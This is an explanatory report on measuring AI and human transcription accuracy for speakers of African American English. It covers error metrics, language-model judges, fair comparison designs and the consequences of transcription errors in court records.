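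Both systems are far out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but the method still works. In 2026, Mojarad and Tang applied a similar approach to the null copula, as in "he a pastor". They tested five open systems on 10,036 utterances from 223 CORAAL speakers. In utterances without a consonant cluster, WER was 9.7 to 13.6 points higher when the speaker left out the verb than when the speaker used it. Dropping the last consonant of a cluster raised WER by at most about 3 points. When both features occurred, their effects were roughly additive, though the results don't rule out a moderate interaction.

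A lower overall WER didn't solve the problem. The larger of two related models had a WER of 42.1%, compared with 47.9% for the smaller one, but leaving out the verb raised its WER by more (13.0 points, compared with 11.1). The results may not hold for current commercial products, because none of the five systems was close to the best available in 2026. The most accurate, the smallest English version of Whisper, had a WER of 28.5%.

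Mojarad and Tang also didn't examine what the systems wrote where the verb was missing. In an eight-word utterance, adding a single "is" raises WER by 12.5 percentage points and usually leaves the meaning unchanged. Harmless additions could therefore explain much of the effect, but probably not all of it, because the systems were also less likely to get certain other words right in utterances with a missing verb. The coding scheme would separate harmless additions from other errors.

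### Scores for similarity of meaning

Hand coding is slow, so evaluators would like software to measure changes in meaning. One method uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text. Texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings, which score close to 1 on a common measure called cosine similarity.

*Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (Sharma, Baneras-Roux et al., 2026) tested such scores against human preferences. In the study, 119 volunteers saw a reference and two ASR transcripts and chose the transcript that better preserved the meaning, read more fluently and was easier to understand. When the volunteers were unanimous, the transcript they chose had the lower WER 75.5% of the time. It had the lower character error rate (CER), which counts wrong letters instead of words, 86.3% of the time. The best embedding score matched the volunteers'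 choice slightly more often than CER, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Sharma and colleagues recommend reporting CER by default, but CER would be a poor way to find harmful errors in AAE. For "They're at the house", the system changed only two of the 20 characters in the reference, a CER of 10%. For "I saw him", it left out five of 14 characters, a CER of 36%. The second transcript is the harmless one, yet its CER is more than three times as high. The volunteers' preferences are also an imperfect guide for testimony. The volunteers read transcripts of audiobooks without hearing the audio, and they were told to judge meaning together with fluency, which a system can improve by rewriting a dialect.

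Embedding scores may also miss the difference between "They be" and "They're". In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) compared AAE tweets with standard versions written by people and found an average similarity of 0.92. The average was above 0.98 for standard texts and the AAE versions a program made from them, and 0.41 for unrelated texts. High scores are appropriate when the two versions mean the same thing. But a standardized transcript that loses the habitual meaning would probably score about as high, because it would differ from the original by only a word or two.

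Small words can reverse a sentence's meaning without lowering its similarity score. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example where two sentences about grant funding had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. However, *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) warns that many tests of this weakness are unfair, because the reversed sentences usually change only a word or two of the original, while the faithful paraphrases replace most of the words. This difference in shared wording makes embeddings look worse at handling negation than they are.

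A fair test for transcription would compare errors that change the same small number of words. For example, a metric should rate "the coffee be cold" as more similar to "the coffee is usually cold" than to "the coffee is cold", even though the faithful version has an extra word. If a metric fails on many such sentences, evaluators shouldn't use it to measure harm to AAE speakers.

In medicine, Ellis and colleagues found that embedding and other meaning-based scores tracked clinicians' ratings better than WER did, but no type of metric reliably separated dangerous errors from safe ones.

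### Language models as judges

An evaluator can instead ask a language model whether an error changes the meaning. Ellis and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and automatically refined its instructions on examples that the clinicians had rated. On 50 new cases, Gemini matched the agreed ratings 90% of the time, compared with 94% and 80% for the two clinicians' original ratings.

This is promising, but the test covered only 50 cases, and several of the researchers worked for Ufonia, a company that sells automated medical calls. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also drafted the reference transcripts for Ufonia's calls, and people then corrected them. If they missed an error, the judge would compare the ASR output with its own mistake.

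Researchers also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge of transcripts in 19 languages for *WAXAL* (2026), a collection of recordings in African languages, and found it a reliable substitute for native speakers' ratings. Gemini's instructions distinguished harmless differences in dialect or spelling from serious fabrications. With AAE, a similar instruction could lead a judge to excuse "They're at the house" as a harmless dialect difference.

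*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested how well language models recognize AAE grammar in 100 excerpts from CORAAL interviews. A linguist had found habitual "be" in 12 of them, and every model identified all 12. GPT-4.1 mini also wrongly flagged 12 other excerpts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged four. With its reasoning mode on, Gemini made no mistakes on habitual "be", but it reported a missing "is" or "are" in 20 excerpts where the linguist had found none. The test was small, and much stronger models are now available.

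A model could also recognize a feature without correctly judging whether a transcript has preserved its meaning. For example, it could recognize habitual "be" and still treat "are" as an acceptable correction. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* gives some reason to expect this. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six open models preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". All six models generally favored standard English even after AAE, most strongly when the AAE contained negative concord. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found a related problem in reward models, which score answers during chatbot training. These models' accuracy in predicting human preferences was about 4% lower on AAE texts.

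A judge that misreads AAE would repeat the bias of a bad reference, even if the evaluator had a good one. In the audit described earlier, errors changed the meaning of 40 out of 400 AAE utterances and 20 out of 400 SAE utterances. Suppose a judge raises no false alarms and catches 90% of the harmful errors in SAE but only half of those in AAE. It would flag 20 AAE utterances and 18 SAE utterances, shrinking the gap from 5 percentage points to half a point, even though it would be right about more than 97% of the 800 utterances.

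*Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) recommends two common precautions: swapping the order of the texts and combining several rounds of judgments. These reduce random variation, but they wouldn't correct a judge that always reads "be" as "is".

Before using a judge, the evaluator should test it on pairs with known answers, including rewrites that change AAE grammar without changing the meaning. Without these rewrites, a judge that flags every change to the dialect could pass the test.

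| Speaker said | Transcript | Does the meaning change? |
|---|---|---|
| He a pastor | He's a pastor | No |
| I didn't see nobody | I didn't see anybody | No |
| I didn't see nobody | I saw somebody | Yes (negation) |
| They be at the house | They're at the house | Yes (time) |
| She BIN married | She used to be married | Yes (time) |

If the judge does well, it can code the whole audit while people who know AAE code a random sample from each group. The evaluator can then correct the judge's rate for each group the same way they correct WER. In the example above, a large enough sample would show that the judge misses half of the harmful errors in AAE.

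## Comparing AI with human transcribers on the same speech

A court or law firm considering AI transcription needs to know whether the AI makes more mistakes than the people it would replace, and for which speakers. The AI's error rate alone doesn't answer this, even if it is accurate. A system that gets 12% of AAE speakers' words wrong would be a bad replacement for a transcriber who gets 5% wrong, but a good one for a transcriber who gets 17% wrong.

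### Two misleading comparisons

A buyer usually has two figures already, the 95% accuracy on a reporter's certificate and the WER that the AI company advertises, but they were measured on different speech. The company chose its own recordings, and the reporter's exam, as Jones and Kalbfeld point out, doesn't cover nonstandard dialects. An advertised WER of 8% therefore doesn't show that the reporter is 3 points better. The 95% is also the exam's pass mark, so it doesn't show how well reporters usually do, even on the exam.

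The buyer also cannot use the Philadelphia court reporters' average accuracy of 82.9% on AAE to conclude that any system with a WER below 17% is better than a court reporter, because a company's recordings of AAE speakers may contain far fewer dialect features than the Philadelphia sentences did. The buyer needs scores for the person and the AI on the same speech.

Scoring the AI against the court reporter's own transcript uses the same speech for both and takes little extra work, because courts already have the transcripts. But it gives the reporter an error rate of zero by definition, so the AI can at best tie. If the two transcripts differ on 12% of words, the AI's measured error rate would be about 12% whether the AI or the reporter made all the mistakes.

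### A fair design

The person and the AI should work from the same audio, in the conditions the buyer expects. For a transcription service this is simple, because both can receive the same file. A court reporter, however, hears the witness live, sees who is speaking and can ask for a repeat, while the AI gets only what the microphones pick up. If a court is choosing between the two, the evaluator should let the reporter work normally and give the AI the courtroom recording. The AI's score will then include the effect of bad microphones. To separate that effect from the AI's own mistakes, the evaluator can also have other people transcribe the recording.

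The human and AI transcribers should follow the same rules on fillers and grammar and have the same list of names. If a court reporter knows in advance that the case involves a Mr. Okonkwo, the AI should have the name too.

One reporter can't represent the whole profession. Of the reporters tested in Philadelphia, the best got 91.2% of words right and the worst 58.4%, so a system at 80% would be less accurate than one and far more accurate than the other. The evaluator should test several people and report the spread as well as the average. The evaluator should also record the AI system's version and the test date, because companies keep updating their products.

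The reference transcript must be independent of both the reporter and the AI, so it shouldn't come from the reporter's colleagues or from correcting the AI's draft. An adjudicated reference or a script meets this condition.

Scoring should be blind. For WER, this mostly means setting the rules for standardizing spelling and punctuation before anyone sees the results, then applying them to every transcript. The people who classify changes in meaning may guess which transcripts came from software, since leftover stenotype code identifies a human reporter's work. Removing page layouts and company formatting makes guessing harder.

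Finally, the evaluator should test the AI both alone and with human correction, because many buyers would have someone check the output. The checkers in the test should be the people who would do the job in practice, with the same amount of time. The error rates in this table are invented.

| Speakers | Reporter | AI alone | AI with human correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE (90% of words) | 4% | 6% | 3% |
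| AAE (10% of words) | 17% | 14% | 12% |
| Everyone | 5.3% | 6.8% | 3.9% |

Overall, the reporter is more accurate than the AI alone, but the AI is more accurate for AAE speakers. An evaluator who reported only the bottom row would miss this difference.

Correction halves the AI's error rate for SAE speakers but lowers it by only a seventh for AAE speakers, as might happen if the correctors don't know AAE and leave mistakes like "Ben" in place. Both groups get better transcripts, but the gap between them grows from 8 points to 9. The error rate for each group matters more than the gap, because a buyer who wanted the smallest gap would choose the AI alone and reject the option with the fewest errors for both groups.

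The evaluator should also record how long correction takes. If correcting the AI's draft takes as long as transcribing from scratch, it would be fairer to compare the corrected transcript with one by a reporter who has the same amount of time to replay the audio.

### Human and AI services on Black English

Walker's 2026 chapter comes closest to this design. It describes an experiment that tested private transcription services, some human and some AI, on both Black English and SAE. Both kinds of service made more mistakes on Black English, and the mistakes often changed or obscured the meaning in ways that could matter legally.

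In *Introduction*, Grieshofer and Haworth (2026), who edited the book that contains the chapter, add that US courts use the companies Walker tested and that the speakers of Black English were men. Some mistakes came from unfamiliarity with the dialect's sounds, grammar and vocabulary, and others from unfamiliarity with the culture, including typical names. Some transcripts added people who didn't exist, much as one Philadelphia reporter turned "been" into a man called Ben.

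The result is strong enough to reject one tempting idea, that a court could remove the disparity just by switching from people to software or from software to people. But it doesn't tell a buyer which to choose. The chapter's abstract gives the direction of the difference and no error rates, and very different rates would fit it:

| | People, SAE | People, Black English | AI, SAE | AI, Black English |
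|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility A | 3% | 12% | 8% | 16% |
| Possibility B | 4% | 18% | 5% | 10% |

In both of these invented cases, human transcribers and AI do worse on Black English, but its speakers should prefer the humans in the first case and the AI in the second.

Walker's results may also not apply to official court reporters, who work live, or to women. Some audits of ASR have found that dialect and gender interact. In the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues used, the average WER was 41% for Black men and 30% for Black women, compared with 21% for white men and 17% for white women. They suggest that one reason is that the Black men used more AAE features per word than the Black women. According to Georgia Tech's account of another study, systems transcribed women less accurately than men when both spoke SAE, but among speakers of minority dialects, men had the least accurate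 transcripts.

### What identical phrases can rule out

Koenecke and colleagues published their audit in 2020, so its error rates describe products that no longer exist in that form. The audit also did not test human transcribers. It is still worth studying because it tried to find out why the systems did worse on Black speakers.

All five systems had a higher word error rate (WER) for Black speakers than for white speakers. Microsoft's was the most accurate, with a WER of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's was the least, at 45% and 23%. These averages understate how often a transcript was unusable. If a WER above 50% makes a transcript unusable, that was true of 23% of the clips of Black speakers and 1.6% of those of white speakers.

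The researchers listed every word that each system had ever produced, and these lists covered 98% to 99% of the words each group spoke. This suggests that missing vocabulary doesn't explain the higher error rates for Black speakers. The researchers also tested whether the Black speakers' sentences were harder to predict. They couldn't inspect the companies' own language models, but on three public models the Black speakers' transcripts were slightly easier to predict on average, probably because those speakers used fewer different words. Individual AAE constructions such as "he a pastor" were harder to predict.

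The researchers then looked for phrases that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. They found 206, each five to eight words long, such as "and then a lot of the". Microsoft's WER on these was 13% for Black speakers and 7% for white speakers, and Apple's was 28% and 12%. The average rates across the five systems were about 19% and 10%.

Koenecke and colleagues describe this gap as equally large. The ratio is about two to one on both the phrases and the full recordings, but the gap in percentage points falls from 16 on the full recordings to 10 on the phrases. Since the words were the same, differences in vocabulary and grammar can't explain those 10 points. The researchers attribute them to how the systems processed pronunciation, rhythm and pitch.

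Region and recording equipment could still explain some of the difference. The white speakers came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States, and interviewers in Princeville, where error rates were highest, recorded on cassette tape. The researchers argue that neither factor is likely to change the main result, partly because WER rose with the number of AAE features in a clip.

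The phrases were also matched by their transcripts, so the speakers may not have said exactly the same thing. If a transcriber had written "he's a pastor" when a Black speaker said "he a pastor", the phrase could have matched a white speaker's "he's a pastor". This probably happened rarely, because the transcribers of the Black speakers' interviews knew AAE. But the researchers replaced "tryna" with "trying to" and "aks" with "ask" before comparing the texts, so some matching phrases may have sounded more different than they look in the transcripts.

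The test also doesn't show that grammar causes few errors. It included a phrase only if a white Californian had said it too, which excludes most of the grammar particular to AAE. In a sample of longer clips, averaging 47 words, a linguist found 3.5 AAE features of pronunciation per clip and 0.5 of grammar. Grammatical features therefore appeared about once every 94 words, so they could cause many errors in the sentences that contain them and still add little to the average WER.

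### Four systems in the Pacific Northwest

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided the regional problem by using speakers who were all long-time residents of the Pacific Northwest. The 16 speakers were four African Americans, four white Americans, four ChicanX (Mexican American) speakers and four members of the Yakama, a Native American people in Washington State, with two men and two women in each group. They read words aloud in the frame "write ___ today", producing about four hours of speech.

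| Speakers | Apple | Amazon | Google | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 24% | 9% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| White | 14% | 7% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| ChicanX | 24% | 13% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Yakama | 24% | 12% | 23% | 23% | 21% |

IBM's system had the same WER for African American and white speakers, although Scott and colleagues write that the gaps were consistent across the systems. That doesn't make IBM's system a good choice for African Americans, because its WER for them was 21%. Amazon's was only 9%, even though its system had a gap of 2 points between the groups.

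The reference transcripts probably didn't cause much of the gap. Linguists made them by correcting drafts from Microsoft's ASR, which wasn't one of the systems tested, and they knew which words the speakers were supposed to read. The small sample is a bigger concern, because one unusual speaker makes up a quarter of a group. The systems are also old, since Scott and colleagues ran the tests in 2022, although they presented the study at a conference in May 2026.

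To connect the errors with pronunciation, they devised a phonetic error rate. It takes three steps:

1. Linguists write down the sounds that the speaker actually made.
2. A dictionary of regional pronunciations supplies the usual sounds of the words that the ASR system wrote.
3. A program aligns the two sequences and counts substituted, deleted and inserted sounds, just as WER does with words.

If someone says "caught" and the system writes "cot", WER counts the whole word as wrong, but only one of its three sounds differs, so the phonetic error rate is 33%. A system that wrote "elephant" would get the same WER but a much worse phonetic score, so the phonetic score helps an evaluator tell small errors from large ones.

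Across all speakers, the phonetic error rate was 42% to 54% lower than WER, depending on the system. This is only weak evidence that the systems' handling of sound is the main source of bias, which Scott and colleagues treat it as confirming. The phonetic rate gives partial credit for near misses whoever the speaker is, so it would usually be lower even if a system treated every group equally. The reading task also kept the grammar the same in every sentence, so it couldn't have revealed a bias against AAE grammar.

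Their more specific claim, that two vowel patterns cause a disproportionate share of the errors on African American speech, rests on very few cases. The patterns are keeping the vowels of "cot" and "caught" distinct and pronouncing "pin" and "pen" alike. Together, they overlapped with 10 of the 1,854 errors that Apple's system made on African American speakers and 6 of its 1,218 errors on white speakers. That difference is too small to guide a developer's choice of what training data to collect.

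### Newer tests

Mojarad and Tang published the most recent large test on AAE in November 2026, using the transcripts of the CORAAL interviews as the reference. It adds to the evidence that pronunciation and grammar affect AI transcription in different ways. In sentences with no place for "is" or "are", all five systems were more likely to get a word like "test" exactly right when the speaker pronounced the final consonant. The odds were 1.2 times as high for Whisper and about 2.2 times as high for two older systems. A dropped consonant had little effect on the WER of the whole utterance, unlike a missing "is" or "are".

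The test can't measure a racial gap, because every speaker was African American. It also can't show whether human transcribers would have done better. It provides little evidence about what a buyer could get in 2026, because none of the systems tested was close to the best available.

For newer systems, the best evidence is about other accents. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (*Connecting the Dots*, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. They compared mainstream American or standard southern British English with the accent that had the highest average WER in the same set. Most of these highest-WER accents belonged to people who had learned English as a second language. The average WER gap ranged from 9 points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between American and Vietnamese English.

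The gap clearly shrank with newer releases in only two of the eight sets. In one of those two, the best system on Vietnamese English still had a gap of 10 points. Between some releases, WER on a minority accent rose by as much as 65 points, while the systems remained reliable on mainstream American English.

The developers' own tests may help explain this, because a developer who doesn't test on an accent won't notice when a new version gets worse at it. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on English in the systems' technical reports, and only 12 used recordings that took accent diversity into account.

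Errors in the references probably matter less here than in most audits, since at least five of the eight sets are recordings of people reading fixed texts. But the trend is a poor guide to how well the best available product performs. Some of the 16 systems were built to cover more languages or to reproduce Whisper with open data, and their developers didn't expect them to be the most accurate in English. Buyers can also ignore a new release that does worse than an old one. The study is a good reason to test each new version on the speakers who will use it, but it doesn't show how current systems perform on AAE.

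### Who said what in police video

Police body camera recordings are a harder test because several people talk, often at once. In *AI vs. human transcription* (2026), Eric Piza and Savannah Reid of Northeastern University compared AI transcripts with human-edited ones for 176 videos from a large US police department, about 23 hours of footage from 73 incidents. The AI captured much of the same wording but was noticeably worse at identifying who was speaking, especially when several people spoke.

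Ordinary WER would miss speaker attribution errors because it ignores speaker labels. If a suspect says "I had the gun" and the transcript attributes the sentence to an officer, the WER is zero.

*AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) describes a police encounter in Heber City, Utah, in January 2026. *The Princess and the Frog* was playing nearby, and transcription software picked up the dialogue. AI software then used the recording to draft a police report, which stated that the officer had turned into a frog. The software may have transcribed the film perfectly, but the film's characters were mistaken for people at the scene.

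Piza and Reid conclude that AI transcripts are suitable for searching large collections of video but shouldn't replace human transcription where it matters who spoke. This is sensible, but they measured how closely the AI matched the human-edited transcripts, so their results can't show how accurate those transcripts were. The editors probably identified speakers correctly more often than the AI did, particularly if they could watch the video. Agreement on the words is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the editors and the AI could share mistakes, especially if the editors began with a draft from the same software.

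The abstract gives no results by dialect. An evaluator who repeats the study should score each dialect separately, and should do the same for police officers and members of the public. The camera is on the officer's chest, so it will usually record the officer more clearly than the person answering questions, who also has more to lose from a mistake.

### Filling the gap in the evidence

The audits differ in what they scored and what they treated as correct.

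| Study | Scored | Treated as correct | Includes AAE speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Kalbfeld | Court reporters | The script | Yes |
| Koenecke and colleagues | Five ASR systems | Transcripts by human experts | Yes |
| Scott and colleagues | Four ASR systems | Corrected ASR draft of known words | Only four African American speakers |
| Mojarad and Tang | Five ASR systems | Transcripts by people who know AAE | Yes |
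| Metzger and colleagues | 16 ASR systems | Mostly fixed texts | No |
| *AI vs. human transcription* | AI transcripts | Human-edited transcripts | Not reported in the abstract |

Gaps between groups appear across different systems, speakers and kinds of reference, so bad references can't explain all of them. But none of these six studies scored both people and AI against a reference that neither had made. Walker tested both, but without error rates, a buyer can't use even that experiment to judge which is better for speakers of AAE. There is even less evidence on how well the leading systems of late 2026 transcribe AAE.

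A buyer can fill much of this gap with a small trial, because comparing the accuracy of two transcripts doesn't require a full reference. Where the reporter and the AI wrote the same word, both were right or both were wrong, so those words add equally to both error counts. Any difference between the counts comes from the places where the transcripts differ.

For example, the reporter and the AI might transcribe 10,000 words from 20 AAE speakers, 500 from each, and differ on 1,200 of them. People who know AAE listen to those passages, write down what they hear, and then compare it with the two versions without knowing which is which. They find that only the reporter was right on 700 words, only the AI on 400, and neither on 100. The AI therefore made 300 more errors than the reporter, so its error rate is 3 percentage points higher.

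The margin of error depends mainly on the number of speakers. If the AI's disadvantage varies across speakers with a standard deviation of 6 points, the 95% margin with 20 speakers is about 2.8 points, so the reporter's lead is barely distinguishable from chance. Adding 20 speakers would reduce the margin to about 1.9 points. Doubling the number of words from the same 20 speakers would help much less. The buyer should repeat the trial with SAE speakers, since the result may be different for them.

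This method shows which transcript is better but not whether either is good enough. In the example, the AI made 800 errors where the transcripts differed and the reporter made 500. If both had also made the same mistake on another 400 words, their error rates would be 12% and 9%. If they had done so on 1,700 words, the rates would be 25% and 22%, and the reporter's would still be 3 points lower. To find out which pair of rates is closer to the truth, the listeners also have to check a random sample of the passages where the reporter and the AI agree.

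## Using AI transcripts in legal and other official records

The harm a transcription error does depends on what people use the transcript for and whether they can still check it against a recording. In a US court case, many people who rely on the transcript never heard the witness speak.

### How an error moves through a case

If a witness's testimony at trial differs from their deposition transcript, the other side can use the transcript to impeach them, which means attacking their credibility. One sentence in the Philadelphia experiment was "He be done gone to bed when I be getting off work", meaning that he has usually gone to bed by the time the speaker finishes work. A reporter transcribed it as "He is going to bed when I get off work". A witness misquoted like this at a deposition would seem to change their story when they gave the same account at trial. Alger notes that such an error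 could determine whether an alibi holds up.

During the trial, judges and lawyers may consult an unofficial transcript when they argue about objections or what evidence to admit. If jurors ask to hear testimony again, the reporter reads it aloud from the transcript, and some judges give jurors written copies. A juror who heard the witness correctly but only vaguely remembers the testimony will probably trust the transcript.

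Appeal judges depend on the transcript most, because they have no independent way to find out what happened at the trial. A lawyer who joins the case for the appeal didn't hear the witness either. If nobody noticed an error in the transcript during the trial, the judges will in effect treat it as part of the testimony.

Alger describes an error in the official record of a grand jury hearing in a New York double-murder case. According to the record, the prosecution's key witness confessed that he "shot the dude", but he had actually said that he "shut the door". The error came to light only because someone had recorded the hearing by mistake, as grand juries there don't normally allow audio recording. The prosecutor argued in 2020 that correcting the record was enough, while a defense lawyer argued that this and several smaller errors cast doubt on the whole record. Dialect may have had nothing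 to do with the mistake, but nobody could have found it by proofreading, because both versions are ordinary English.

### Why a certified transcript is hard to challenge

The Court Reporter Act (28 U.S.C. § 753) sets the rules for records in federal trial courts, while state courts have their own. The Act requires a verbatim record made by shorthand, machine, electronic sound recording "or any other method", so it doesn't rule out software. Once the reporter or another individual the court has designated certifies a transcript, the Act treats it as "prima facie" correct, which means courts accept it unless someone proves it wrong.

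This presumption applies to an AI transcript only after a designated person certifies it, regardless of the transcript's measured error rate. Any mistakes that person missed then get the same protection as a court reporter's mistakes.

Courts need a rule like this, or a losing party could dispute every line. But it puts the burden of proof on the misquoted speaker. The Act requires the court clerk to keep the original notes or recordings for at least ten years. This helps if there is a recording, but stenotype notes contain only what the reporter heard. If the reporter heard "been" as "Ben", the notes will have "Ben" too, and the transcript will appear correct when checked against them.

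Courts also have clearer remedies for a missing record than for a wrong one. Alger discusses three federal appeals:

- In *United States v. Wilson* (1994), parts of the transcript were missing, reconstructed or in dispute. The court held that this had impaired the appeal and violated the defendant's right to due process.
- In *United States v. Charles* (2002), the reporter had failed to transcribe recordings played at the trial. The court refused to reverse the conviction, because the recordings were available to fill the gap.
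- In *United States v. Green* (2002), the court said that a defendant with a new lawyer may win a reversal if a substantial and significant part of the record is missing. A defendant with the same lawyer must show that the failure caused hardship or prejudice. Green didn't get a new trial, because the defense couldn't identify any discrepancies.

A dialect error leaves no gap in the transcript, so a defendant can't point to the error without already knowing where the transcript is wrong. Finding it usually takes a recording and someone who understands the dialect.

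In *Griffin v. Illinois* (1956), the US Supreme Court held that a state which allows appeals can't deny a poor defendant adequate review because they can't afford a transcript, though the state may provide that review by other means. Alger argues that the right to a transcript should include the right to an accurate one, since an inaccurate transcript also prevents a meaningful appeal. That is a reasonable extension, but *Griffin* concerned access to transcripts and doesn't solve the problem of mistakes in them.

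### Wrong words and wrong interpretations

Commentators often discuss several disputes over AAE together, although only some of them involve a transcript with the wrong words.

The transcript of Rachel Jeantel's deposition is the clearest example of wrong words. She was on the phone with Trayvon Martin shortly before George Zimmerman killed him, and said she heard someone shout "get off!" When the prosecutor asked if she could tell who it was, the transcript gave her answer as "I couldn't know Trayvon" and then "I couldn't hear Trayvon". A linguist who listened to a broadcast of the recording thought she had probably said "I could an' it was Trayvon", which is almost the opposite. The defense used the transcript to attack her credibility at the trial.

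The trial transcript contained another error. Jeantel said "I was been paying attention", and the reporter left out "been". Alger thinks this probably had little effect.

Jurors also had trouble with Jeantel's speech itself. *Language on Trial* (King and Rickford, 2023) describes one juror interrupting to ask what she had said about Zimmerman following Martin. The judge had Jeantel repeat the answer, but told the juror not to ask questions. Another juror later said that Jeantel used unfamiliar phrases and wasn't credible. Her testimony lasted almost six hours, but played no part in more than 16 hours of deliberation.

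This doesn't prove that the deposition transcript changed the verdict. King and Rickford mention other possible causes of the acquittal, including the choice of a second-degree murder charge, the makeup of the jury, and attacks on Martin's character. The jurors also had no transcript of the trial to reread, though they could ask for a playback. A correct deposition transcript would have removed one of the defense's arguments, but the jurors might still have misunderstood or distrusted Jeantel. King and Rickford cite a 2019 study in which jurors found AAE-speaking defendants and defense witnesses less credible than speakers of the standard variety, and returned more guilty verdicts.

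In *United States v. Arnold* (2007), by contrast, the judges disagreed about what a sentence meant. A woman had told a 911 operator "he finna shoot me", and whether prosecutors could use the call as evidence depended partly on whether she was describing a present danger. According to Alger, the majority correctly decided that she was, while Judge Moore, dissenting, took the missing "is" as a sign that she was not.

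Alger adds that a transcriber who tidied up the caller's grammar could have written a misreading into the record. "He is finna shoot me" and "he was finna shoot me" each add one word to a four-word sentence, so both have a WER of 25%, but only "was" removes the present threat.

The Louisiana "lawyer dog" case, *State v. Demesme* (2017), concerned whether a suspect had asked for a lawyer, which would have required the police to stop questioning him. He told them, "why don't you just give me a lawyer dawg", using "dawg" the way other people use "man" or "buddy". The Louisiana Supreme Court declined to hear his case. One judge wrote separately that an "ambiguous and equivocal reference to a 'lawyer dog'" was not a request for counsel.

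Alger suggests that a missing comma after "lawyer" may have contributed to the confusion. An ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed the omission, because WER usually ignores punctuation. But we can't tell whether the comma mattered. The suspect had also begun with "if y'all think I did it", which Alger considers a more plausible reason to find the request ambiguous, although the judge's wording suggests that the reason was "lawyer dog". The separate opinion doesn't establish why the other judges voted as they did.

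Even with more accurate transcription systems, courts will still need people who can interpret the transcripts. *Black English for Lawyers* discusses a 2021 federal appeal in which a defendant had answered "Yea" to a Facebook message asking if he was "tryna get" a gun. The court held that the messages revealed an attempt to trade for the gun, but in AAE, "tryna" can just as naturally mean that someone wants to do something. Better transcription couldn't have helped, because the messages were already in the exact words the two people had typed.

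### Hearings with no record

The strongest argument for AI transcription is that many hearings have no transcript. In *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Super. Ct.* (2026), Chief Justice Guerrero quoted an estimate that California's courts held more than a million civil, family and probate hearings and trials in the year to March 2024 with no way to create an official transcript. That was over 70% of proceedings in those categories. They included cases about domestic violence, child custody and housing.

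Litigants could still get a record if they could afford a private court reporter. Those with low incomes had a right to a free reporter, but courts often had none available, so these litigants had to postpone the hearing or go ahead without one. One legal aid lawyer in San Diego said that more than half of the organization's clients who faced this choice went ahead without a reporter. An appeal usually fails without a record, because the appeal court presumes that the trial court was right. The Family Violence Appellate Project, which brought the case, said it had turned away dozens of abuse survivors because they had no record.

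A state law, section 69957, prohibited courts from recording most of these hearings. In August 2026, the California Supreme Court ruled unanimously that courts must nevertheless provide an official verbatim record to anyone who requests one and can't afford a private reporter. If no reporter is available, the court must make an audio recording.

Court reporters' organizations had argued that courts could hire more reporters and that recordings are unreliable. Several reporters said that microphones miss speakers, long passages are unintelligible, and the staff who monitor the equipment have other duties. Guerrero declined to decide which method was more accurate but wrote that a recording is "better than no record at all".

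Santa Clara County's court responded within four days by dropping its own, narrower recording rule in its *Order Rescinding the General Order re Operation of Electronic Recording Equipment* (2026). By November, Los Angeles County's court had also made it easier for people in some cases to request an official recording (Dangelantonio, 2026, *LA County courts are making it easier to request recordings*).

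The ruling concerned audio recording, not AI. But lawyers can't easily search or quote a recording until it is transcribed, and AI is an obvious way to do that cheaply. *California's court recording mandate leaves questions unanswered* (Moghtaderi, 2026) lists affordability among the unresolved issues, along with whether a recording alone gives people meaningful access to justice.

Oddly, the ruling may also leave speakers of AAE who get a court reporter less able to challenge their transcripts than those who don't. Section 69957 still bars the court from making its own recording of a civil case when a reporter is available, so only people without a reporter are sure to have audio to check the transcript against.

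US courts are also considering using AI to produce the transcript itself. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which advises state courts, has identified benefits and risks of AI transcription, according to the Williamsburg Independent's *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* (2026). NCSC's *Navigating AI in court translation* describes the safeguards one California court used when translating documents with AI. The court hired certified translators to check the output, tracked errors, put disclaimers on translated documents and introduced the system in phases. All four safeguards would also suit transcription, provided that the checkers listen to the recording.

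### Justice Transcribe in England and Wales

The probation service in England and Wales uses an AI tool, Justice Transcribe, to transcribe and summarize meetings between probation officers and the people they supervise for its official records. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) reports that the tool summarized more than 1.2 million meetings between October 2025 and late July 2026. All probation officers had the tool by March 2026. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, officers reported spending less time on notes and producing better records.

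The widely quoted saving of 450,000 staff hours a year is a forecast. The Ministry of Justice says it depends on assumptions about how many staff use the tool, how often they use it, and how much time they save at each meeting. Neither the forecast nor the meeting count measures accuracy, so they can't show whether the tool misquotes people with some accents more than others.

Summaries also need a different test. The tool could transcribe a meeting correctly but summarize it wrongly or leave out the most important sentence. WER can't detect this, because a summary isn't supposed to match the speech word for word. An evaluator can instead use the codes for changed meaning and add one for important omissions. The probation officer who was at the meeting may notice mistakes, but probably not in something they also misunderstood.

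The Ministry of Justice is also testing AI in courts. The Justice AI Unit's *Our Work* describes pilots in which live transcription replaces judges' handwritten notes. According to the ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, a version for judges is in use across the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, although the ministry hasn't yet published the tool's transparency record. Accent matters a great deal there because many people in immigration cases learned English as a second language. Metzger and colleagues found some of their largest gaps for such speakers.

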